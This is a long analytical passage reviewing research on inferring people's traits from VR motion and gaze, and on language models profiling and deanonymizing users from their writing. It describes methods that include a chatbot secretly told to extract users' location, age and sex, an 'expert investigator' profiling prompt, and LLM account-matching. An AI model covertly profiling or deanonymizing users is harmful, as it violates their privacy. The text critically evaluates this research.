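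The 63% score for sex is surprisingly low, given how much research suggests that movement reveals it. Viewers did as well in 1977 when they saw walkers only as points of light. Nair and colleagues cite later laboratory studies that reached 79% and 83%, and one that distinguished children from adults with 66% accuracy. Those studies tracked the whole body, whereas a basic headset system tracks only the head and hands. The survey also had only 91 women to 806 men, so the model had little data on women. The score was low even though the researchers had tuned the model's settings on just two attributes, one of which was sex.

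Adding gaze data to movement data might make inferences more accurate. Nair and colleagues describe a study in which Tricomi and colleagues accurately inferred age and gender from combined eye, head and hand movements. But the study had only about 35 participants, so its small sample is a weakness, as it is in a 20-person test.

### Stress and gaze in ten applications

Jarin and colleagues tested a wider range of sensors and activities, but with far fewer people. Twenty participants used ten popular applications on a Meta Quest Pro, which recorded body motion, gaze, hand joints and facial expression. The applications included social spaces, flight simulators, rhythm games and shooting games. Participants then answered a survey, and the researchers trained models to infer 29 attributes from the sensor data. They wanted to simulate a developer who collects sensor data and personal facts from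 some users, then profiles new users from sensor data alone.

Body motion and facial expression gave high scores for detecting stress, but gaze did much worse, with F1 scores of 49% to 60%. Guessing would give an F1 of around 50% if the two groups are about equal in size, so the lower scores are hardly any evidence that gaze reveals stress.

The result for stress is plausible, because tense people may hold themselves differently and a camera pointed at the face can record a frown. The applications were also likely to provoke different emotions. Jarin and colleagues classed social applications as mostly positive and flight simulators as mostly negative, so the data should include people under some pressure as well as people enjoying themselves. This makes the study better suited to detecting stress than one that used a single rhythm game.

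Twenty people are still too few to show how often such a model would be right about someone new. Even if a model classified 18 of them correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The problem is worse for attributes that divide the group unevenly. Only four participants called themselves unorganized, so everything the model learns about unorganized people comes from those four. If they happen to be shorter than the others, a model that only measures height will seem to detect a personality trait.

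The number of possible comparisons adds to the difficulty. With 29 attributes, four groups of sensors and seven types of application, there are 812 combinations, even without combining sensor groups. If each attribute split the 20 participants into two equal groups and every model's predictions were random, about five of the 812 combinations would still classify at least 16 people correctly. A high score in one combination therefore means little, especially if someone found it by searching for the best result.

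The same 20 people used all ten applications, much as each player in the Beat Saber survey supplied 100 recordings. If the stressed participants happened to be taller, they would be taller in every application, and a model could use height to predict stress in all ten. Predicting a trait well in many applications would therefore show that a pattern is stable in these people, but only a test on new participants could show whether it holds for others.

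The weak gaze scores do not prove that gaze is harmless, because a small study can miss a real effect as easily as it can produce a false one. The method may also have discarded useful information. It averaged gaze direction over one-second blocks, which captures how the eyes moved but not what the person was looking at. Interests or fears would show mainly in what someone looks at or avoids. The study is better evidence of what a general-purpose model can infer from summary statistics than of what an eye tracker could reveal.

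### Tasks designed to reveal a trait

In much of the research on health and mental states, participants do a task chosen to bring out the condition or state being studied. The review by Ibragimov and colleagues includes attempts to diagnose dyslexia from eye movements, relate older adults' head movements to their cognitive functions, tell from the eyes whether someone has understood a word in a recall task, and measure mental load in a driving system intended for autistic people.

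A designed task makes the inference easier. Everyone sees the same thing at the same moment, so differences in their responses are easier to attribute to the people themselves. The researcher can keep the lighting steady so that changes in light don't affect pupil size. The task can also exercise the ability that the condition affects. Someone with dyslexia might move their eyes differently when reading, for example, but an observer would have little chance to notice this in a game with no text. A good result on a designed task is therefore evidence about deliberate testing, and the same model may fail on recordings of ordinary play.

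For *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (2023), Nair, Garrido and colleagues had 50 people try a seemingly innocent escape-room game with puzzles designed to extract personal information. Within a few minutes, the researchers' program had accurately inferred more than 25 attributes, including height, wingspan, age and gender. According to Nair, one puzzle revealed deuteranopia, a form of red-green colour blindness. Others measured reaction time, and the researchers also used the game to assess physical fitness and mental sharpness.

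Ordinary Beat Saber recordings revealed far less about the same traits. The model scored 52% for colour blindness, which is no better than guessing. It scored 55% for fitness and 60% for reaction time, even though those tests compared groups of players who were far apart on each measure. Colour blindness may not show in a person's movements in a rhythm game, but a puzzle that depends on telling red from green can reveal it in seconds.

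The comparison is limited because the escape-room program also used microphones and cameras, and 50 people are too few to give precise accuracies for most attributes. Still, it shows that a trait that is nearly undetectable in passive recordings can be easy to find for an observer who controls the application. Developers have that control because they decide what the user will see and do next, while another player watching an avatar usually doesn't.

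Some bodily measurements may not need a special task. Breathing and heartbeats move the head very slightly, and Ibragimov and colleagues list several studies that try to recover vital signs from a headset's motion sensors, as well as one on blood pressure. The observer measures a physical signal more or less directly instead of comparing the wearer statistically with other people, so age and income are much less likely to produce a misleading result.

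Detecting such tiny movements probably requires a fairly still wearer and data as accurate as the device maker has. Vital signs also fall short of a diagnosis. Heart rate rises with exertion and excitement, so an observer who measured it during a fast song would learn little about the player's health.

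## How accurately can language models infer traits from what people write?

Language models score much higher at guessing personal facts from text than other models do from headset motion. In 2023, guesses by OpenAI's GPT-4 matched 85% of the personal facts that human readers had found in Reddit comments. But the Reddit users had stated or nearly stated most of those facts. In a 2026 test on real ChatGPT histories, researchers first removed messages in which people described themselves. A model then guessed gender correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 66% for always answering "male".

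Most research on AI and privacy concerns risks other than attribute inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classified 1,322 papers from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with training data that models had memorized or with cryptographic protection for chats. Attribute inference and two other topics made up the remaining 8%.

### Reddit users and an expert investigator

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test in *Beyond Memorization*. They took 5,814 public comments by 520 Reddit users from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as those for a city, a profession or new parents. Nobody had asked the users about their traits, so two of the researchers read the comments and worked out eight attributes by hand, including income and relationship status, which took about 112 hours. They rated how certain they were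 of each answer and how hard it had been to find. The test used the 1,066 answers they were at least quite certain of.

The researchers told each model that it was an expert investigator with years of experience in online profiling and that the task was a guessing game. They asked it to reason step by step, then give three ranked guesses for each attribute. The human readers had seen the names of the forums and could search the web, but the models had only the dated comments. GPT-4 was the best of the nine models. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. GPT-4 took less than half an hour and cost about $20.

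| Attribute | Answers tested | GPT-4's first guess right | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 2 |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | open |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 4 |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | open |
| Age, within five years | 120 | 78.3% | open |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | open |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 6 |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 5 |

Staab and colleagues do not report how often random guesses would be right on the Reddit data, but with three guesses per attribute the rate is high. Three guesses at a person's sex are certain to include the right answer, and three guesses at relationship status, which has four options, will include it 75% of the time. Three random guesses at each of the four attributes with fixed options would score 45% on the whole test, even if every guess about location, birthplace, age and occupation were wrong. One guess at each would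 score about 20%, so the top-1 result is more impressive than the top-3 result. The 86% for location stands out most, because the model had to name a place without a list to choose from.

The two readers, not the Reddit users, supplied the correct answers, so the test left out every fact that the readers could not find. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, and GPT-4 was marked correct on about 911 of them, or 22%. It may have guessed others correctly, but the test had no answers to check them against. The model also scores a point when it makes the same mistake as a reader, such as assuming that a male nurse is a woman. When both readers labelled the same quarter of the data, they agreed on 222 of 246 answers. This shows that they read the comments in the same way, but they could still have made the same mistakes.

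Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on data that other people had labelled, from a 2018 competition to profile Twitter users. Given 100 tweets from each user, GPT-4 identified the sex of 1,715 out of 1,900 users, or 90%. Guessing would score about 50%, and the best system in the competition had scored 82% on a different selection of users. This is stronger evidence that the model could infer sex from everyday writing, although some users had probably mentioned their sex in their tweets.

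### Stated facts, cues and stereotypes

Suppose Marta posts this to an online gardening group: "Nearly a tenner for my prescription, then I cut through the ginnel and still missed the tram. At least my youngest is back from uni."

She says that she takes prescribed medicine, and the word "youngest" implies that she has more than one child. The other inferences require background knowledge. England charges just under £10 for each prescribed item, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland charge nothing, so she probably lives in England. People aged 60 and over do not pay, so she is probably under 60, and having a child at university suggests she is at least about 40. "Ginnel" is a northern English word for an alley, and few northern cities have trams, which points to Manchester or Sheffield. Each cue is weak by itself, but together they suggest that she lives in one of these two cities and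 is between about 40 and 60.

Nothing in the post reveals whether Marta is a man or a woman. A model may still guess that she is a woman because she gardens and writes about her children. That guess would be right, but the model would guess the same about a father who wrote the same words. The guess relies on a stereotype, unlike the guess about England, which is based on how much people pay for medicine.

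Staab and colleagues give examples of both kinds of reasoning. GPT-4 inferred that one writer was in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre particularly common there. In a simulated chat, a model inferred that someone might be male because they had cleared snow from a driveway.

The readers rated the difficulty of the 1,184 answers they first recorded. They rated 311 as explicit, as when a Reddit user gives their age, and another 561 as needing hardly any reasoning, as when someone mentions a wife. The other 312, or 26%, took real thought or a web search. The high scores therefore mostly show that a model can read a long series of comments and pick out what people have said about themselves.

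GPT-4 also did well on the harder cases. For location, age, occupation, birthplace and income, it got 85% of the explicit answers right and 78% of those that took the readers some thought. It got 69% of the hardest right, but there were only 13 of these. When software masked names, places, dates and numbers in the comments, accuracy fell to 44% on the explicit answers but only to 62% on the hardest, which was one fewer correct answer.

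People find it hard to tell which details in their writing reveal their traits. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short pieces of text, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

### Newer models and invented users

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private to protect the people in it, so later researchers have mostly used invented users. Staab's group published 525 synthetic examples, each a reply to one question. GPT-4's accuracy on them was 73.7% overall, ranging from 94.7% on the easiest to 64.7% on the hardest. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues then built a larger dataset called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). They simulated Reddit by having language models write comments as people with invented profiles.

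In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used both datasets to study defences against newer models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any defence, the open models (those anyone can download and run) inferred about 50% of the attributes correctly.

This doesn't mean that models have become worse since 2023. Open models were already behind in Staab's test, where the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 66%. Reddit users in that test had also written 11 comments each on average, while a synthetic example from the same research group contains a single reply. A fair comparison between generations would require testing old and new models on the same texts.

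Synthetic text also has a weakness that more data cannot fix. A model told to write as a 31-year-old engineer in Zurich includes details that its training data associates with such a person. Another model, trained on much of the same text, may infer the traits more easily from those details than from a real engineer's writing.

The same problem affects a simulation in which Staab and colleagues secretly instructed a chatbot to find out users' location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot's first guess was right 60.3% of the time for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. The accuracy for sex is well below the 97.8% on Reddit, and random guessing would be right about 50% of the time if the profiles included as many women as men.

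### Simulated conversations about mental health

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) studied how much a single conversation about mental health reveals to someone who reads it. They took 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a large survey of the US population. A third of these people had low psychological distress, a third moderate and a third serious, so the group was far more distressed than the population. They tried to recover 21 attributes for each person, including depression, counselling, medication, age, occupation and region.

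Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that had not seen the profile. The user sent about 12 messages per conversation on average. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript without the profile and gave up to three ranked guesses for every attribute it found evidence for.

On average, the model guessed nine of the 21 attributes per conversation. For the attributes it guessed, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Multiplying these rates by nine gives 6.9 and 8.5 correct attributes per conversation, or 33% and 40% of a profile.

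The study does not separate inference from disclosure. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as disclosed whenever the model guessed it, whether the user had said "I have anxiety" or only hinted at it. They note that users tended to state facts such as age and marital status explicitly when these came up. The model guessed the user's sex in only 61 of 240 conversations and was right in all 61, as one would expect if it guessed only after a clear statement.

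Guessing from population frequencies might also score well on some attributes, but the study includes no such baseline. The model was right about sexual orientation in 93% of the 43 cases where it guessed. Always answering "straight" might do about as well, since the great majority of American adults are straight. For the distress score, the researchers sampled three levels equally, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The model's first guess was right 64.8% of the time.

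When a model gets three guesses, its result on the distress score is almost meaningless, because the score has only three levels and a model that lists them all cannot be wrong. Wang and colleagues point this out, but it also undermines one of their main findings, that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes. The distress score is one of the six, and by itself it counted as exposed in 229 conversations. Two of the others are yes-or-no questions about counselling, so two guesses can cover every answer. The finding that 45% of conversations exposed all six means more, although the model still got three guesses.

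The most serious weakness is that Claude, which simulated the speaker, had access to the profile. Wang and colleagues, with advice from a psychotherapist, instructed it to "treat your personal information as private by default" and to deflect questions that felt too sensitive, but also to let its distress score shape its mood. When GPT-5.4 correctly inferred that score, it was partly detecting how Claude acts out a level of distress. Real people with the same score might hide it, joke about it or talk about something else.

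To check how realistic the simulated conversations were, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on real counselling transcripts from a public collection called HOPE. The model guessed an average of 9.03 attributes per simulated conversation and 9.11 per real one, but the rates for 17 of the 21 individual attributes differed significantly.

| Attribute | Model made a guess, simulated | Model made a guess, real counselling | First guess right, simulated |
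|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% | 95% |
| Distress score | 96% | 48% | 65% |
| Level of depression | 86% | 27% | 73% |
| Age | 47% | 88% | 87% |
| Education | 28% | 60% | 58% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% | 100% |

The simulated speakers revealed too much about their symptoms and too little about the rest of their lives. If the model had guessed the simulated speakers' mental health conditions only as often as it guessed real clients', with the same accuracy, it would have identified them correctly in about 55% of conversations instead of 93%. For sex, the same calculation raises the figure from 25% to 86%. Real clients' emotional tone also varied much more from one message to the next.

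The guesses about real clients can't be checked, because the HOPE transcripts come without profiles. The transcripts also record people talking to counsellors, who ask different questions than a chatbot would. The study's 33% and 41% are best read as estimates for simulated people. For real users, the total could be similar but would probably include more facts about their background and fewer about their symptoms.

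### Real ChatGPT histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used real conversations instead of simulated ones. The researchers paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age, gender and country. The donors had written 1.24 million messages, and a model classed 34.5% of them as containing personal information, most often about work, education or daily habits. About 4% of these disclosures concerned physical health, and 3% concerned religion.

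The researchers then used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to find and remove messages in which people described themselves, such as one that begins "As a single mother". They used the same model to predict the three attributes from the remaining messages in 1,057 histories.

| Attribute | Model's accuracy | Always giving the most common answer | Model's F1 | F1 of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
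| Country | 81% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age, in four brackets | 52% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Zaman and Garimella report F1 scores, averaged over the groups and weighted by group size. The accuracies can be calculated from the size of each group and the share of it that the model got right. The advantage over guessing looks much smaller when measured by accuracy, especially for gender, because guessing "man" every time would be right for two-thirds of the donors. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, the model would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For age, the model was barely better than a conventional program that used simple features of the text, which had an F1 of 0.48.

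The result for country is much stronger, but the remaining messages may still have stated where people lived. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that software removed names of places and organizations, but when describing their method, they write that they used it only to count disclosures, and only in English. The filter that removed messages looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and background, so it could have missed a request for a dentist in Lagos. Many Brazilians also wrote in Portuguese, and a filter of this kind would not hide that clue to their country.

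The mistakes show how much the model relied on stereotypes. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of men but only 50% of women, and it classed 165 of the 360 women as men. It put a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country. When it chose a country outside the four in the study, it named the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time. It did not place any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket, so it would probably have placed Marta in a younger one.

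Zaman and Garimella also read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses. Four assumptions recurred: that people with technical interests are men, that people with technical skill are Western, that people fluent in English are American, and that people with contemporary interests are young. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached an answer, but these assumptions closely match this model's errors.

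Relying on a stereotype can make a model more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. If most of the programmers in a sample are men, a model that assumes programmers are men will score well and seem to threaten everyone's privacy. It is less likely to classify a female programmer correctly, but an advertiser or employer who trusts its guess will treat her as a man.

A subset of 212 Indian donors also gave their religion, education, income and vote in the 2024 election. The model's F1 from ChatGPT histories was 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting. If about 80% of the donors were Hindu, as in India as a whole, always answering "Hindu" would also give an F1 of 0.71 for religion. The model inferred religion better from YouTube searches, with an F1 of 0.83, perhaps because people look for religious songs and festivals there.

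### Personality

Personality can't be observed directly, so researchers compare a model's guesses with people's answers to a questionnaire. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, did this with about 62,000 ChatGPT chats donated by 668 people. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the donors lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that accuracy was up to 60% for traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability.

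"Up to" describes the best result, so other traits must have scored lower. An accuracy of 60% would be modest for two equal groups, where chance is 50%, but nearly twice the chance rate of 33% for three equal groups.

Two other studies used conversations arranged by researchers. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models the transcripts of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The interviewees had filled in a short personality questionnaire in the same session. The researchers concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality from natural speech, and urged caution about using them in psychology or medicine.

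*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) tested a GPT-4 chatbot that talked to people directly. When the chatbot was instructed to draw out relevant information, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with the questionnaire scores, which accounts for only about 20% of the variation between people. An observer who controls the conversation can ask about the trait, just as the designer of an escape-room game can build a puzzle that tests for colour blindness.

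### Matching anonymous accounts

Observers can link anonymous accounts by what people write as well as by how they move. Linking accounts by text once took a skilled investigator hours per person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can now do it cheaply for large numbers of people.

In their main test, the researchers tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, from a pool of about 89,000 users. These people had openly linked their two accounts, so the researchers knew the correct matches, and they removed names and links from the forum accounts before the test. When set so that 99% of the matches it reported were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

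The system found a smaller share of the accounts as the number of candidates grew, as happens with motion and gaze, but the decline was gradual. When the researchers allowed one match in ten to be wrong, the system found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. They estimate it would find about 45% among a million.

The amount people had written about the same things mattered more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues used only opinions of films to try to match what 9,781 Reddit users had written in a general film forum with what they had written in more specialized ones. When one in ten of its matches was wrong, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A third test used everything that 5,000 Reddit users had written in two periods at least a year apart. The system matched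 about a third of them among 10,000 candidates, and 99% of its matches were correct.

In the LinkedIn test, the system relied mainly on what people had said about their work, education and lives, and did not need to recognize their writing style. People can therefore be identified without giving their names, because many ordinary facts that each fit thousands of people may together fit only one.

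Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test subjects were easier to find than most anonymous users. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile from a forum account has little reason to be careful in their comments. Every person in the main tests had an account to find. In most real searches, some people would not, so false matches would make up a much larger share of all matches, as with the Beat Saber players. If only one person in 100 had an account on the forum, and the system produced wrong matches at the same rate as in the test, about half of its matches would be false even at the strictest setting.

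One experiment tested whether a model could identify people who really were anonymous from their conversations with an AI. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews that its model conducted with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues selected 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and had a model with web access try to identify them. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. They could only check by comparing each transcript with the scientist's public record, so the true number is uncertain. Published research is also unusually easy to search for, and most people who talk to an assistant have no papers online describing their work.

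## What do deployed assistants infer about their users without being asked?

In most studies of what writing reveals, researchers told a model to infer facts about a person. People who use an assistant for recipes or letters don't give it that instruction. Its answers can still vary with a user's earlier messages, name or dialect, but in real conversations the topic explains far more of this variation than the user's age, gender or ethnicity. OpenAI restricts ChatGPT accounts that it predicts belong to people under 18, which is the clearest case of deliberate inference in everyday use.

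### Guessing, representing, storing and acting

Suppose Marta asks an assistant for dinners she can cook with shaky hands. If someone then asked the model what illness she might have, it could name Parkinson's disease, but this guess on request would show only what the model can do. The model might also represent the disease, meaning its internal activity while processing her message already reflects a likely diagnosis. The assistant's software might store a note that she has a tremor, and the assistant might act on her message by suggesting pre-chopped vegetables.

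Each of these can happen without the others. The assistant can suggest chopped vegetables because Marta mentioned her hands, even if nothing in its activity corresponds to a disease. A stored note may only repeat what she said, so *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) treats memory and inference separately.

### Reading traits from a model's internal activity

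A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer before it produces each word. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for users' traits in the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. At each layer, it has 5,120 activations for each word or part of a word. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. A probe multiplies each activation x by a learned weight w, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

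p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀))

If a probe this simple can tell older users from younger ones, the activations must contain information related to age.

The researchers had no real conversations labelled with users' traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 invented ones. Their instructions gave the user's trait and included a line such as "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." They trained probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. Before reading the activations, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", which amounts to asking the model for a guess. But a second set of probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's last message without that added text, was still 91% to 96% accurate.

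The researchers also used the second set to test whether changing the model's activations would change its answers. While the model wrote a reply, they shifted its activations in ten layers in the direction that a probe associated with, say, female users. They then repeated the question with a shift towards male users. For each trait, they chose 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 judged which reply suited which kind of user, and guessing would have been right half the time.

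| Trait | Chance rate | Probe, after the added sentence | Classifier using only the wording | Replies matched to the right user after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, four groups | 25% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender, two groups | 50% | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education, three groups | 33% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status, three groups | 33% | 97% | 96% | 97% |

Some of the changes affected facts as well as style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

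The figures for wording come from a later check by Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. It did about as well as the probes without access to any language model's activations. The invented users' wording evidently revealed their traits, so a probe could succeed just because the activations preserve that wording. Garg concludes that the high accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model has an internal representation of its user.

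The steering experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's replies, showing that activations related to gender or income can affect advice. However, the researchers strongly shifted those activations in a chosen direction, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model infers a user's gender or income by itself.

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings during a chat and tried it with 19 people. After six messages, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Describing everyone as a college-educated adult woman would have been right more often, at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

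The dashboard's mistakes were more informative. One man noticed that it showed him as female and that the assistant kept suggesting dresses, although he had said nothing about his gender. The researchers saw several such cases, in which a reading was wrong about the person but matched how the assistant treated them. These are anecdotes, but they come from ordinary requests in which nobody asked the model to guess the user's traits or altered its activations.

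### What the model would say about its user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied the answers models give about their users, not whether those answers are true. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get around safety rules. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, education and whether the user seemed to want the truth. They then trained a program to compress a model's activations at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers that could reproduce the model's answers.

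Probes could recover most of those answers from the 128 numbers, with F1 scores averaging 0.66 to 0.68 across the three models. The activations came from the conversation alone, before the model was asked any question, so they already contained information that would shape its guess. Garg's objection still applies because Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random numbers rather than with a classifier based on wording, which might also have predicted the model's answers.

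According to the study, earlier probes looked so accurate because they were trained and tested on messages with an explicit cue about the user. Such probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more messages of that kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A probe can learn to recognize a statement such as "I am a teacher" without learning how teachers usually write.

Changing the 128 numbers changed the model's answers about its user. In Llama 3.1, the targeted answer switched 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. The intervention also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so the researchers had not isolated one trait at a time. In another test, changing what the model inferred about the user's intent changed whether it refused an identically worded harmful request.

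The results are much weaker when researchers compare a model's guesses with what real users report about themselves. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and people who had described their own backgrounds. They asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, to infer seven traits from a single conversation, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It did better than always giving the most common answer on only two traits, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). For ethnicity, it scored 68.4%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 73.2%.

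Probes of two smaller models did little better. Their best F1 scores were around 0.4 when choosing among all the groups for a trait and around 0.7 when choosing between two groups of equal size. One conversation contains much less information than the complete ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, from which a model identified gender correctly 76% of the time. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more information than these tests provided.

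### Changes in advice

An assistant could treat people differently even if it cannot name their traits. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this by putting each PRISM conversation before questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking. They then compared the answers Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to different groups of users. In some of the five areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men.

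Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to "yes" and "no". They used thousands of conversations for each question, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For medical and legal questions, they also chose the ones on which each model was least certain.

Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the test with three other models and recorded the models' answers. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two furthest-apart groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 2.5 answers out of 50. But recommendations from two individual conversations could differ by $20,000, so something other than group membership had a large effect.

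In one analysis of Llama 3.1, the topic and other measured features of a conversation accounted for 78% of the variation in the model's salary recommendations. Topic was the strongest predictor. The model recommended asking for higher salaries to people who had been discussing luxury travel, and lower ones to people who had been discussing a job search or a tight budget. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Google's Gemma 3 recommended to two users.

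| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added $173 to $184 to the difference, while changing the group added $3 to $14. Groups can still receive unequal advice because they tend to discuss different things. For example, younger people in PRISM talked more about looking for work, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. This can happen without the model inferring anyone's age. Telling the models to ignore users' characteristics helped only with political questions.

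*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate the two explanations by comparing dialogues on the same topic that differ only in cues such as food, hobbies and cultural references. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, so they are less realistic than conversations with real users.

### Names, dialect and earlier conversations

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several ways an assistant might pick up a user's race or gender. They sent GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. Some prompts began with a note, written like a stored memory, that gave the user's first name. Others used African American English, followed an earlier conversation or stated the user's race.

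The researchers also asked the models to name the user's race from the same prompts, with "unknown" as an option. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race. The rate fell to between 8.6% and 35.6% when the prompt used a name, depending on which list the name came from, and to 9.7% when the prompt was in dialect. All three models identified Black users less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations.

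OLMo 2, one of the smaller models, never classed a user as Black because of dialect, but dialect changed its advice more than that of the other two models. Grammar and vocabulary must therefore have affected its answers in some way other than through a guess about race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the guess did seem to matter. Its recommendations were about $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White, while the race the researchers had meant to signal made a difference of only $238.

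The type of cue often determined which group seemed to be favoured. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and subject, Black users seemed to get more favourable answers with at least one cue and less favourable ones with another. A test that relied on one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time for race and nearly a quarter of the time for gender. So a different response to the name "Tyrone" does not show how an assistant treats Black users in general, or even that it has inferred the user's race.

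### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a separate model to predict whether ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The company's announcement, *Our approach to age prediction*, also lists the user's stated age. The system can still reach a conclusion that conflicts with the date of birth a user gives.

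Only one of these signals, the topics, comes from what people write, so an error rate for the whole system would be little help in judging how accurately age can be inferred from a conversation alone. The help page gives no error rate, only the statement that age prediction "is not perfect".

If the system classifies a user as under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which has no advertisements and reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*, the system treats users as teenagers when it is unsure of their age. This protects more children but also misclassifies more adults as teenagers.

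The number of adults an age-detection system wrongly restricts depends on the mix of users, which also mattered in the searches for known Beat Saber players. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors. A system that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version.

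An adult whose account the system moves in this way gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can do so through Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days. OpenAI says it never receives them, only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

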